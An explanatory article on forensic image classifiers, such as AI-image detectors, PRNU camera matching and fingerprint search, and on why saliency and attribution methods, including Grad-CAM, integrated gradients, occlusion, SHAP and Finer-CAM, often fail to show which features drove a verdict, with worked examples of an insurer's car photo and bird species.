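# Which features drive a forensic image classifier's decision, and why it is hard to tell

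## What is a forensic image classifier, and what would it mean to explain its decision?

A forensic image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that sorts images or traces into classes so that its output can serve as evidence. The classes may be "real" and "AI-generated", or "same person" and "different person". Newsrooms, social media platforms and police investigators can all use such programs. Developers train the network on labelled examples rather than writing rules for it to follow. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The trained network then classifies new images without giving reasons, and anyone who has to act on a result, including a judge, is likely to ask for one.

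### The forensic tasks

The most familiar task is telling AI-generated pictures from photographs. Early image generators often left obvious flaws, such as odd colours or inconsistent lighting. Newer ones can produce pictures with no visible flaws, but Boato, Montibeller and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Guess, Escalate*, point out that every generator still leaves faint statistical marks in the pixels, called generation traces.

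Other classifiers look for edits to real photographs. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) lists three kinds: splicing (pasting in material from another picture), copy-move (duplicating part of the same picture) and inpainting (filling a region with invented content). Networks for this work often return a map of the pixels they classify as altered. This map is part of the network's verdict on the picture's history, and it does not explain why the network marked those pixels and not others.

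Source camera identification asks which device took a picture. It relies on small manufacturing variations that make each pixel of a sensor read the light slightly too high or too low, always by the same proportion. This effect is called photo response non-uniformity (PRNU), and *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method for using it. An examiner collects some photographs from the suspect phone (20 in the paper's experiments), smooths each one with a denoiser and subtracts the smooth version from the original, which leaves mostly noise. Combining the results suppresses the random noise and leaves the sensor's fixed pattern. The software then extracts the noise from the questioned picture and correlates it with that pattern over the whole frame. The score is the squared correlation when the two are aligned, divided by the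 average squared correlation when the software shifts one against the other. Because the match depends on the sum over all pixels, no single pixel identifies the phone.

Fingerprint comparison has moved from hand-defined features towards learned ones. *AFID* (Oblak, Haraksim and Peer, 2026) describes a system in which a network turns each print into a list of 768 numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how alike the prints are. In operational use, a search through millions of reference prints produces a ranked list of candidates, which a human examiner then reviews. The examiner is still needed because the right candidate came first in only 67.6% of searches on SD 27, a now-withdrawn test collection of marks of the kind found at crime scenes.

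### One photograph, from pixels to a probability

Suppose an insurer receives a photograph of a dented car door through a web form that shrinks every upload to 256 × 256 pixels and saves it as a JPEG. The insurer runs the file through a detector like the one Wang, Zhang and colleagues built in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019). They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network (CNN) already trained to recognise everyday objects, and trained it further on 720,000 images, half of them real and half made by a single generator, ProGAN.

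The detector cuts a square of 224 × 224 pixels from the centre of the photograph, which gives 150,528 numbers because each pixel has a red, green and blue value. The first layer slides small filters over these numbers. Each filter is a grid of weights, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Where brightness is uniform, the products add up to 0. Over an edge where brightness jumps from 10 to 50 from left to right, they add up to 120. The grid of all these sums is a feature map, which records where the filter's pattern occurs. *Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), an early forensic application of ResNet-50, gives the example of a filter that responds to a circle anywhere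 in the image. In practice, training sets the weights, so nobody chooses what the filters respond to.

Later layers apply filters to the feature maps from earlier layers, so they respond to combinations of the patterns those layers detected. The maps become coarser and more numerous with depth. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that uses the same network, gives the layer sizes as 64 maps of 112 × 112 cells near the start and 2,048 maps of 7 × 7 cells at the end. Average pooling then replaces each of those last maps with the mean of its 49 cells, leaving 2,048 numbers, a₁ to a₂₀₄₈, and no explicit record of where in the image each pattern occurred.

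The final layer is a weighted sum:

z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈a₂₀₄₈

The result z is the logit, the raw score for "fake", and the function p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, so when *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025) counts an image as synthetic if its score exceeds 0, the threshold is a probability of one half. If the car door gets z = 3.5, the insurer reads "97% fake". The share of such pictures that really are fake may differ from 97% because, as Boato and colleagues complain, developers in this field rarely calibrate their scores against actual error rates. Many recent detectors use transformers, a different network design, instead of convolutions, but they also produce a single score.

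### Why the weights are not a reason

Every one of these steps is arithmetic that anyone with the file of weights can repeat, so in that sense nothing about the verdict is hidden. But the calculation is large. PyTorch's reference page *resnet50* lists 25,557,032 weights for the standard ResNet-50. Replacing its 1,000-class output layer with a single logit leaves about 23.5 million, and processing one image takes roughly four billion operations.

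*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes understanding a model as a whole from understanding its individual parts. ResNet-50 allows neither, because no person can work through its four billion operations, and a single weight of 0.013 in the thirty-first layer means nothing apart from the millions around it. A formula for scoring loan applications, by contrast, might add up five named quantities, such as income and outstanding debt. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) treats models of that sort as interpretable by design, because a reader knows what each term is and can see what it contributes. The last layer of ResNet-50 has the same form, so the insurer could print its 2,048 terms in order of size and might see that feature 1,107 added 0.4 to the logit. The printout would not show what feature 1,107 is in a picture of a car door, and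 there may be no word for it.

### Evidence that people cannot see

The same network can recognise cows or detect generated images, but the two tasks depend on very different things in the image. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) compares such a detector with a good object recogniser, which gives the same answer however someone has compressed or resized the file, provided that the content is still there. The usual preparation of images for ResNet-50 even shrinks them before cropping, because this does not harm object recognition. A detector cannot rely on content, since a fake cow and a real one show the same animal. It has to rely on low-level marks, which ordinary processing can weaken, remove or imitate.

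Mandelli and colleagues describe the best-known kind of generation trace. Many generators work on a small internal grid and enlarge the result in steps, which leaves a weak ripple that repeats at fixed intervals. An image's Fourier spectrum shows how strongly patterns of each spacing are present, and the ripple appears there as peaks at periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels. To make the peaks clearer, analysts usually remove the visible scene first and often average the spectra of many images. The ripple is not tied to any one part of the picture and can run through sky, skin and car paint alike.

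JPEG, the format in which most photographs are shared, interferes with traces like these. The encoder divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, rounding the fine ones most coarsely because viewers barely notice the loss. A quality setting controls how coarse the rounding is. The rounding removes faint fine detail, which contains much of the forensic signal. It also leaves slight seams between blocks, which form a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels, the same period as some generation peaks. Mandelli and colleagues used only uncompressed images in their experiment for this reason, and they note that resizing and rotation also leave marks in the spectrum. *From Detection to Localization* (2026) adds that enhancement filters also weaken the spatial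 cues, and that the spectral cues vary with the generator's design. The insurer's web form has therefore changed the evidence before the detector analyzes it.

### Three questions in one "why"

Someone who asks why the detector called the car door fake may want to know where in the image the evidence is, which property of the image the detector relied on, or whether that property is a legitimate sign of forgery.

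Say the insurer's software also produces an attribution map, a heatmap that divides the credit for the logit among the pixels, and the map is brightest over the dent. The claims handler concludes that someone painted the dent in with an AI tool. That may be right, if the tool left its ripple there and the network responded to it. But the dent could be genuine, and the phone's own software could have smoothed that part of the door so heavily that the network responded to the missing sensor noise. Or the network could be responding to JPEG seams, which stand out on smooth paint, because the fakes in its training set were JPEGs and the real photographs were not. All three explanations fit the same map. The map has one number for each location and doesn't identify the property the network responded to, so at most it can show where the evidence is. When the cue covers the whole frame, it can't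 show even that. If shrinking the file raised the score, no patch of the picture holds the evidence, yet the map will still be brighter in some places than in others.

Guo, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling intra-person fingerprint similarity via deep contrastive learning*, trained a pair of identical networks to tell whether prints from two different fingers belong to the same person. To find out which property of the prints made this possible, they reduced the prints to maps that each kept one property, then trained and tested networks on those maps. Maps of ridge direction worked almost as well as the full prints. Maps of minutiae, the ridge endings and forks used in traditional matching, did barely better than guessing. The experiment shows that ridge direction is enough for the task, but it does not quite prove that the networks trained on full prints used it. Heatmaps of the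 networks are consistent with that explanation, since they highlighted areas where the ridges turn sharply.

Even when we know exactly what property a classifier measures, we can doubt whether it is legitimate evidence for the decision. PRNU matching, for example, uses a published formula. But when Loison and colleagues tested it on 30 recent smartphones, the scores for right and wrong phones overlapped considerably, most of all for the iPhone 17 Pro Max. Part of the correlation came from a component that all phones of one model share, which is fair evidence about the model but poor evidence about the individual phone. Similarly, signs that someone has saved a file twice are a classic clue to editing, but they don't prove that a generator made the picture.

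A verdict is easier to explain when we state what it is being compared with. Mucsányi and colleagues stress that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else, and often don't state the alternative. If we ask only why a photograph was classified as fake and not real, any cue could be the answer. If the claimant's other photograph went through the same web form and was classified as real, we can ask the narrower question of why the two verdicts differ, and the form becomes a much less likely explanation.

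### Faithfulness, plausibility and shortcuts

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reports what changed the classifier's output. Its plausibility is how right it looks to a person, regardless of what the classifier did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, gives the distinction its usual form. In its example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. The claims handler faces the same risk if the glow over the dent doesn't show what changed the classifier's output.

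An explanation short enough to be useful can't be perfectly faithful, only more or less so. The complete account of the classifier's verdict is the weights and the arithmetic, and Mucsányi and colleagues argue that anything much simpler has to leave out some of the true causes.

A shortcut is a cue that tracks the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the classifier is meant to detect. A common example is a network that has seen cows mostly on grass and fails to recognise a cow on a beach. The forensic equivalent is a detector whose training fakes were all JPEGs, and researchers have measured such effects in working detectors. Ricker and colleagues follow Robert Geirhos and others in defining a shortcut as a rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that does not. High accuracy on a matching test set is therefore no evidence against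 a shortcut, and neither is a faithful explanation, which may correctly show that the classifier relies on one. Recognising the cue as a shortcut requires knowledge of how cameras, generators and file formats work.

With cows, plausibility is a rough check, because anyone can see whether a heatmap highlights the animal or the grass. This check barely works for a forensic heatmap, because its bright patches may or may not fall on ripples too faint for the eye to see. Faithfulness has to be measured, and it can only be measured indirectly. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes for language models, researchers cannot observe the decision process itself, so they rely on proxies that each make their own assumptions, and the conclusions can change from one task or model to the next.

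## How do saliency and attribution methods work out which pixels mattered?

An attribution method takes a network, a picture and one of the network's scores, usually the logit, and gives every pixel or region a number. Depending on the method, that number can be a slope, meaning how fast the logit would change if the pixel changed slightly. It can also be the pixel's share of the difference in logit between this picture and a reference picture, or the drop in the score when someone covers the pixel. People call all of these "importance", but they are different quantities and can rank the same picture's pixels differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order.

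### Slopes: gradients and SmoothGrad

If a classifier's score were a plain weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended this idea to deep networks. A network's logit z is not a weighted sum, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one picture x a weighted sum approximates it:

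z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where gᵢ = ∂z/∂xᵢ

Here δᵢ is a small change to pixel value i, and gᵢ is the slope of the logit with respect to that value. If the slope is 0.02 for the green value of one pixel on the insurer's car door, raising that value by one step adds about 0.02 to the logit. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all 150,528 slopes in a single pass from the logit to the pixels. For each pixel, the map shows the largest of the three slopes, ignoring the sign.

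Gradient maps usually look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked for a cause by changing a picture along a short line, so slightly that the two ends looked identical. The classification stayed correct throughout, but the slopes at a single pixel fluctuated sharply. Their remedy is to add random noise ε to the picture, compute the map M, repeat this n times with fresh noise and average the results:

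SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

Adding noise equal to 10–20% of the picture's brightness range gave the clearest maps, and using more than about 50 noisy copies made little difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye because nobody knows what the correct map is, and they acknowledged that the speckle might accurately show what the network uses.

Noise at this level is a greater concern with forensic classifiers. On a scale from 0 to 255, 10% noise has a standard deviation of about 25 levels, which can hide a faint generation trace. The method then averages slopes from pictures that barely contain the evidence.

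### Shares of a difference: integrated gradients

A pixel can contribute a lot to the score even when the score's slope with respect to that pixel is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, although the whole score is due to x. Researchers call this saturation.

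Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by collecting slopes along a path. The path starts at a reference picture x′, called the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the actual picture x, so with a black baseline the photograph gradually brightens from nothing. The average slope for each pixel value, multiplied by how far that value moved, is its share:

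IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂z(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ] dα

The shares always add up to the change in output:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … = z(x) − z(x′)

This follows from calculus. Each small step along the path changes the logit by slope times movement, summed over all pixel values, and these changes add up to the full difference between the starting and ending logits. If the car door has a logit of 3.5 and the black picture has −1.5, the shares total 5. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and comparing the shares' total with that difference shows whether it used enough steps.

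A share therefore has meaning only relative to its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, and they use a black picture for object recognition. With that baseline, any pixel that is exactly black in the photograph gets a share of 0, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, however the network uses it. Smilkov and colleagues make the same point about maps that multiply gradients by pixel values, which can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including a blurred copy of the picture, the average training picture (an even grey for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs), and many training pictures, each used as a baseline, with the results averaged. Changing the baseline can change both the total and how it is divided among the pixels.

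Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT also produce shares, but they work backwards through the layers. Under the basic LRP rule, each unit divides its credit among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit holds 2 points of credit and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. DeepLIFT does something similar with differences from a baseline. The maps can depend on the network's wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks whose outputs match on every input but whose LRP and DeepLIFT maps differ. Integrated gradients give both networks the same map.

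### Regions instead of pixels: Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which respond to complex patterns and still keep a rough record of position. Their method first computes the slope of the logit with respect to every cell of every feature map. Averaging the slopes over the Z cells of map k gives that map, or channel, a single weight αₖ. The heatmap L is the weighted sum of the feature maps Aₖ, with negative values set to zero:

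αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂z/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

The logit z of the insurer's detector is a weighted sum of the maps' 49-cell averages, with weights wₖ, plus a constant b, so αₖ is wₖ/49. Before negative values are set to zero, the 49 values of L therefore add up to exactly z − b. Selvaraju and colleagues show that for networks of this design their method reduces to an older one, class activation mapping (CAM).

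The cut-off removes negative contributions from the heatmap. Suppose b is 0, some cells contribute a total of 5 to the "fake" logit, and others contribute a total of −1.5. The logit is 3.5, but the heatmap shows only the positive contributions, so the claims handler can't see that part of the picture counted as evidence that it was real.

The grid is also very coarse. Each of its 49 cells corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, so a ripple that repeats every 8 pixels fits into one cell four times in each direction. Interpolation enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and smooths it, but adds no detail. Each cell's value also depends on a much wider area than its own square. The formula can use different scores, and *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between two classes' logits.

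### Covering parts of the picture: occlusion, RISE and LIME

Gradients require access to the network's weights, which a company that sells a detector may not provide. Anyone who can submit pictures and read the scores can use occlusion instead, a technique that *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to CNNs. The user slides a patch over the picture and records the drop at each position:

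drop = f(x) − f(x with the patch covered)

Here f is whatever score the detector returns. Each drop is the effect of removing one patch while everything else stays in place.

RISE covers many places at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate small random grids of zeros and ones, enlarge them smoothly, shift them by a random amount and multiply the picture by each resulting mask. A 2026 application to industrial inspection, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), used 4,000 masks made from 8 × 8 grids. The value for pixel λ is an average of the masks at that pixel, weighted by the scores:

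S(λ) = [1/(N × E[M])] × [f(x ⊙ M₁)M₁(λ) + … + f(x ⊙ M_N)M_N(λ)]

N is the number of masks, E[M] is the average mask value and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes S(λ) more simply as the average score over the masked pictures in which pixel λ is visible, ignoring the smoothing of the masks. Petsiuk and colleagues start from coarse grids because switching pixels off one by one can change the score erratically and would require far more samples.

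LIME fits a simple model to similar data. The software divides the picture into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and switches random combinations of them off. It then looks for a weighted sum g that predicts the scores from the list z of which superpixels were on (here z is a list of ones and zeros, not the logit):

minimise Σ π(z) × [f(x masked by z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

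The weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models. The coefficients of g become the map. Petsiuk and colleagues criticise the dependence on superpixels, which may not match the regions the network uses. This mismatch seems especially likely in forensics, because superpixels follow visible edges and the traces left by image generation don't have to.

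### Averaging over every order: Shapley values

Covering one region at a time shows its effect only when all the others are present. Shapley values, which come from game theory, take an average over other situations as well. Imagine adding regions to an empty picture in random order and noting how much the score rises when region i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

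φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of regions that does not contain i, d is the number of regions, and v(S) is the score with only the regions in S present, minus the score of the empty picture. The factor with factorials is the probability that a random ordering puts exactly the regions in S before i. The values add up to the total change in score, as they do with integrated gradients. SHAP, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies these values to machine learning. An exact calculation for 20 regions requires over a million scores, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample. KernelSHAP, one of these methods, is LIME's regression with a particular choice of weights and no penalty.

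The formula doesn't specify how to compute v(S) when regions are absent. One option is to replace them with reference values, and another is to average the detector's output over the pictures one would expect given the regions that are present. Suppose a detector responds only to a generator's ripple, but half the pictures in the data have both the ripple and JPEG seams, and the other half have neither. If absent traces are set to 0, the ripple gets a credit of 1 and the seams get 0. Under the second option, each gets 0.25 because the seams predict the ripple, even though the detector ignores the seams. Sarpong and Commey report that experts disagree about which option to prefer. Some critics object that the first scores combinations that never occur in real data, while others say the second confuses association with cause.

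### Following attention through a transformer

Transformers cut a picture into patches and represent each one by a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch's list takes in a weighted mixture of the others, and the weights are called attention. Attention rollout combines these weights across all L layers:

R = [(A₁ + I)/2] × [(A₂ + I)/2] × … × [(A_L + I)/2]

A₁ to A_L are the tables of attention weights. The formula includes the identity matrix I because each patch also carries its own list forward. If a patch takes 0.4 of its mixture from itself and 0.6 from a neighbour, the formula counts this as 0.7 and 0.3. Multiplying the resulting tables gives an estimate of how much of each original patch reaches the final layer.

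This formula does not include the logit. Reversing the sign of every number in the detector's final layer would change "fake" to "real" but leave the rollout map the same. The map shows where information could flow, not how that information affected the verdict. Sarpong and Commey add that quite different attention weights can lead to almost the same prediction.

### Two traces, either of which is enough

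Now suppose that a detector's score depends on two traces, a generator's ripple (x₁) and JPEG seams (x₂), each of which can be absent (0) or present (1):

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

The score is 0 with neither trace and 1 with either or both. The questioned picture has both, which puts it at (1, 1), where the term inside the maximum is −1 and both slopes are therefore 0. Removing the ripple gives f(0, 1) = 1 and removing the seams gives f(1, 0) = 1, so occlusion also gives both traces 0.

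Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) follow the points (α, α). Both slopes are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each trace gets 0.5. The Shapley values are also 0.5 each, because whichever trace is added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing. If we move the baseline to (1, 0), where the ripple is already present, the score is 1 along the whole path and integrated gradients give both traces 0.

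The table compares this with a detector that requires both traces, f = x₁x₂, an example from Sarpong and Commey. Each cell gives the values for x₁ and x₂. The RISE masks show each trace half the time. LIME weights all four combinations equally and uses no penalty.

| Method | Either trace is enough | Only both together are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
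| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Shapley values, absent = 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| RISE | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LIME | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

All of these numbers are computed correctly. Weakening the ripple slightly would leave the first detector's score unchanged, and so would removing it completely. The two traces together do account for a rise of 1, and the function treats them identically. Starting from (1, 0), there is no rise to divide between them. SmoothGrad would also give practically 0 for this detector, because noise of 10–20% almost never moves the picture back to where the function slopes. The RISE values are average scores, not shares of the rise, so a pixel with no influence on the score would still get 0.75, the average over all masks. LIME's coefficients depend on how local the fit is, and both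 shrink towards 0 if the version with neither trace gets almost no weight.

Each trace gets a share of 0.5 in both detectors, but if an expert completely discredited one trace, only the second detector's verdict would be overturned. A court can't tell which case applies from a map that shows two equally bright traces. Occlusion does distinguish the detectors, but it gives both traces a score of zero in the first, which could lead an examiner to conclude wrongly that neither mattered.

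So the first detector has no single deciding feature for a better method to find. Either the ripple or the seams alone were enough for the verdict, so neither was necessary. Any method that selects one of them has to break the tie by a convention. On a path that adds the ripple in full before the seams, the ripple gets 1 and the seams get 0. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing the path whose shares vary most, so that the map concentrates on a few pixels. Here that rule assigns all the credit to one trace, but the choice of trace is arbitrary. A complete answer would list the score for every combination of traces, which is 4 scores for two traces and 1,024 for ten, provided that someone already knows which traces to test.

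### What does a picture without the trace look like?

In the example, "absent" means 0. With real pictures, anyone who uses integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE, LIME or Shapley values has to decide what a missing feature looks like, or the software may decide for them without their noticing. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) explains that masking a picture after preprocessing amounts to filling the gaps with whatever colour the preprocessing turns into zero. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour, the gaps are filled with a grey, not black.

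A plain patch is a reasonable replacement for part of an everyday object because it doesn't contain the object, but Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may classify an oval piece of a picture on a plain canvas as a balloon. Blurring avoids hard edges, but they found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Choosing how to remove a region is harder with forensic classifiers, because they respond to traces of processing and every way of removing a region is a form of processing. A black square has hard borders and no sensor noise. If the insurer's detector treats missing sensor noise as a sign of generation, covering the dent could raise the logit from 3.5 to 4.2. Occlusion would then give the dent a score of −0.7 and mark it as evidence that the photograph is real, although the square caused the change. Blurring removes faint traces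 better than it removes large objects such as cows, but it also removes the sensor noise and leaves a smooth patch that resembles retouching. Sarpong and Commey describe a method that fills the gap with realistic content from a generative model, to keep the test pictures natural. If the classifier detects AI-generated images, this method would add the kind of trace it responds to.

Traces that cover the whole frame are also redundant, like the two traces above. Covering the dent leaves the ripple everywhere else, so the logit may hardly change wherever the patch goes, and the occlusion map could be almost blank even if the ripple alone determined the verdict. With integrated gradients from a black baseline, halving the brightness of every pixel also halves the ripple, so the ripple stays equally strong relative to the scene until the picture is completely black. The scene and the trace fade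 together, so the shares do not separate them.

A baseline is easier to interpret when it differs from the questioned picture in one known way. The insurer could keep the 256 × 256 version of the car door from just before the web form saves it as a JPEG, and use that as x′. The shares would then add up to the change in the logit that this compression caused. A total near zero would mean that the compression made no difference to this verdict. It would not prove that the detector ignores JPEG seams, because another trace might already have been enough for the verdict, as with the baseline (1, 0).

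## Why do these maps miss the details that separate two similar classes?

Fine-grained classification means telling apart classes that look almost alike, and birds are its standard test. Heatmaps of bird photographs are easier to check by eye than those of forensic images, because birdwatchers know which features distinguish species and can see whether a map highlights them.

### Birds, where people can check the answer

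Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, describe the usual collection, known as CUB-200 or CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even for expert birdwatchers. The researchers took the species names from an online field guide and a list of 312 visual attributes, such as belly colours and beak shapes, from a bird-identification tool. Paid online workers drew a box around each bird, recorded its attributes and marked the positions of 15 body parts. Software can use these positions to check whether a map's bright area falls on the wing.

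In 2011, a program working from whole photographs identified the right species only 10.3% of the time. *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification* (Rong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reported 85.58% with ResNet-50, the network used in the insurer's detector. Such scores may be somewhat too high, because these networks usually train first on ImageNet, and Caltech warns on the CUB dataset's page that some CUB photographs also appear there.

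The male Blue Grosbeak, one of CUB's species, is a mostly blue songbird. The Grandala, a Himalayan bird, is also blue, and the main visible difference is the colour of the wings. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Finer-CAM, made a Grad-CAM map for a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, and it was brightest on the body. Their map for "Grandala" on the same photograph was nearly identical. The blue body helps to rule out pelicans, but it can't explain why the network chose the grosbeak over the Grandala. Someone who saw only the first map would wrongly conclude that the blue body decided the classification.

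### One class's score and the difference between two

A classifier for 200 species computes 200 logits. Each is a weighted sum of the same features, with its own set of weights. The standard formula for turning logits into probabilities makes the ratio between two classes c and d depend only on the difference between their logits:

p_c / p_d = e^(z_c − z_d)

If the blue body adds 2 to both classes' logits, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. But a Grad-CAM map for the grosbeak is computed from the grosbeak's logit, z_c, alone, so it includes the body's full contribution of 2.

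When a network averages its last feature maps, Grad-CAM weights those maps by the class's final-layer weights, up to a constant, so two classes with similar weights get similar Grad-CAM maps. Zhang and colleagues compared the weights of every pair of classes and found that most pairs have little in common, but that each class has a few others with similar weights. They think the calculation is sound and the problem is what it explains. Grad-CAM shows what raised the grosbeak score, while a birdwatcher wants to know why the network chose the grosbeak over the Grandala. An explanation of why a network chose one class over another is called a contrastive explanation.

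Finer-CAM changes only the score that the map explains. It replaces z_c with z_c − γz_d, where d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. The slope of a difference is the difference of the slopes, so the weight of each feature map becomes:

αₖ(c, d) = αₖ(c) − γαₖ(d)

The rest of Grad-CAM stays the same. The method needs no picture of a Grandala, because the network already contains the Grandala's weights.

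Suppose there are only two features, a blue body and a wing pattern, each with a strength of 1 where it occurs. The grosbeak's weights are 2.0 for the body and 1.0 for the wing, and the Grandala's are 2.0 and 0.2. The grosbeak map then has these values:

| γ | Body | Wing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Grad-CAM) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The grosbeak's logit is 3.0, with 2.0 from the body and 1.0 from the wing. The Grandala's is 2.2, with 2.0 from the body and 0.2 from the wing. The whole difference of 0.8 comes from the wing, and it gives the grosbeak a probability of 69% in a choice between these two species alone. Yet the plain map for the grosbeak is twice as bright on the body as on the wing, and the plain map for the Grandala is also brightest on the body.

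The method explains the difference that decides between the two species only when γ = 1. Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 by default. In the example, the quantity explained is then 3.0 − 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.68, which the classifier never uses, and almost half of it still comes from the body. They chose 0.6 based on test results. By default, they also average the weights over comparisons with the three most similar classes.

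Subtracting one finished Grad-CAM heatmap from the other would not give the same result as Finer-CAM, because Grad-CAM has already set negative values to zero. For example, if a white belly lowers the grosbeak's logit by 1 and the Grandala's by 3, it favours the grosbeak by 2, which Finer-CAM shows at γ = 1. Both Grad-CAM maps are zero at the belly, so their difference is zero too.

The features that matter also depend on which class the network's choice is compared with. For an Andean Siskin, a small yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest, but the similar species have yellow parts too. Finer-CAM highlighted the wing when the siskin was compared with the Patagonian Sierra Finch, the head when it was compared with the Canary, and the back when it was compared with the Bananaquit. So even for one network and one photograph, no single feature explains why the network classified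 the bird as a siskin.

### How much does the comparison improve the maps?

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by masking the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and recording how much this narrowed the gap in probability between the target class and the most similar class. They call this the relative drop. They also measured localisation, the share of a map's brightness that falls inside the box around the object. The table gives their results for Grad-CAM and for Finer-CAM built on Grad-CAM, with classifiers based on CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures.

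| Dataset | Relative drop, Grad-CAM | Relative drop, Finer-CAM | Localisation, Grad-CAM | Localisation, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | – | – |
| Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.561 | 0.565 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| FishVista | 0.177 | 0.193 | – | – |

The gains in relative drop are consistent but small. Zhang and colleagues tested three base methods and two networks on all five datasets, and the relative drop at 5% rose in 29 of the 30 combinations. On CUB, the increase over Grad-CAM was about one percentage point of probability. Scores on the older deletion test, which masks more and more of the picture and tracks only the target class, hardly changed.

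Part of the gain comes from the choice of measure. Finer-CAM highlights pixels that favour the target over a rival, and masking those pixels raises the relative drop. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing with the runner-up class optimises the measure directly. On Birds-525, comparing with the runner-up scored 0.198, but comparing with the fourth-ranked class scored 0.174, the same as plain Grad-CAM.

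Localisation can't show whether a map highlights the wing, because the box surrounds the whole bird. A map that covers the entire body evenly gets almost the best possible score, and so does one that highlights only the feet. The rise from 0.582 to 0.629 means that less of the brightness falls on the background.

The classifier behind the CUB figures was also weak, with an accuracy of 58.4%. In the failures that Zhang and colleagues show, the classifier had often picked the wrong class. Finer-CAM did no better than Grad-CAM in those cases, where an explanation would be most useful.

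### Maps for the wrong class

The overlap between maps in the grosbeak example is common. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, took correctly classified everyday pictures and made one map for the network's first choice and another for its second. They then measured what fraction of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps shared. A method passed if the typical overlap was significantly below half, which is a lenient standard. Grad-CAM failed on three of the four networks tested, including ResNet-50.

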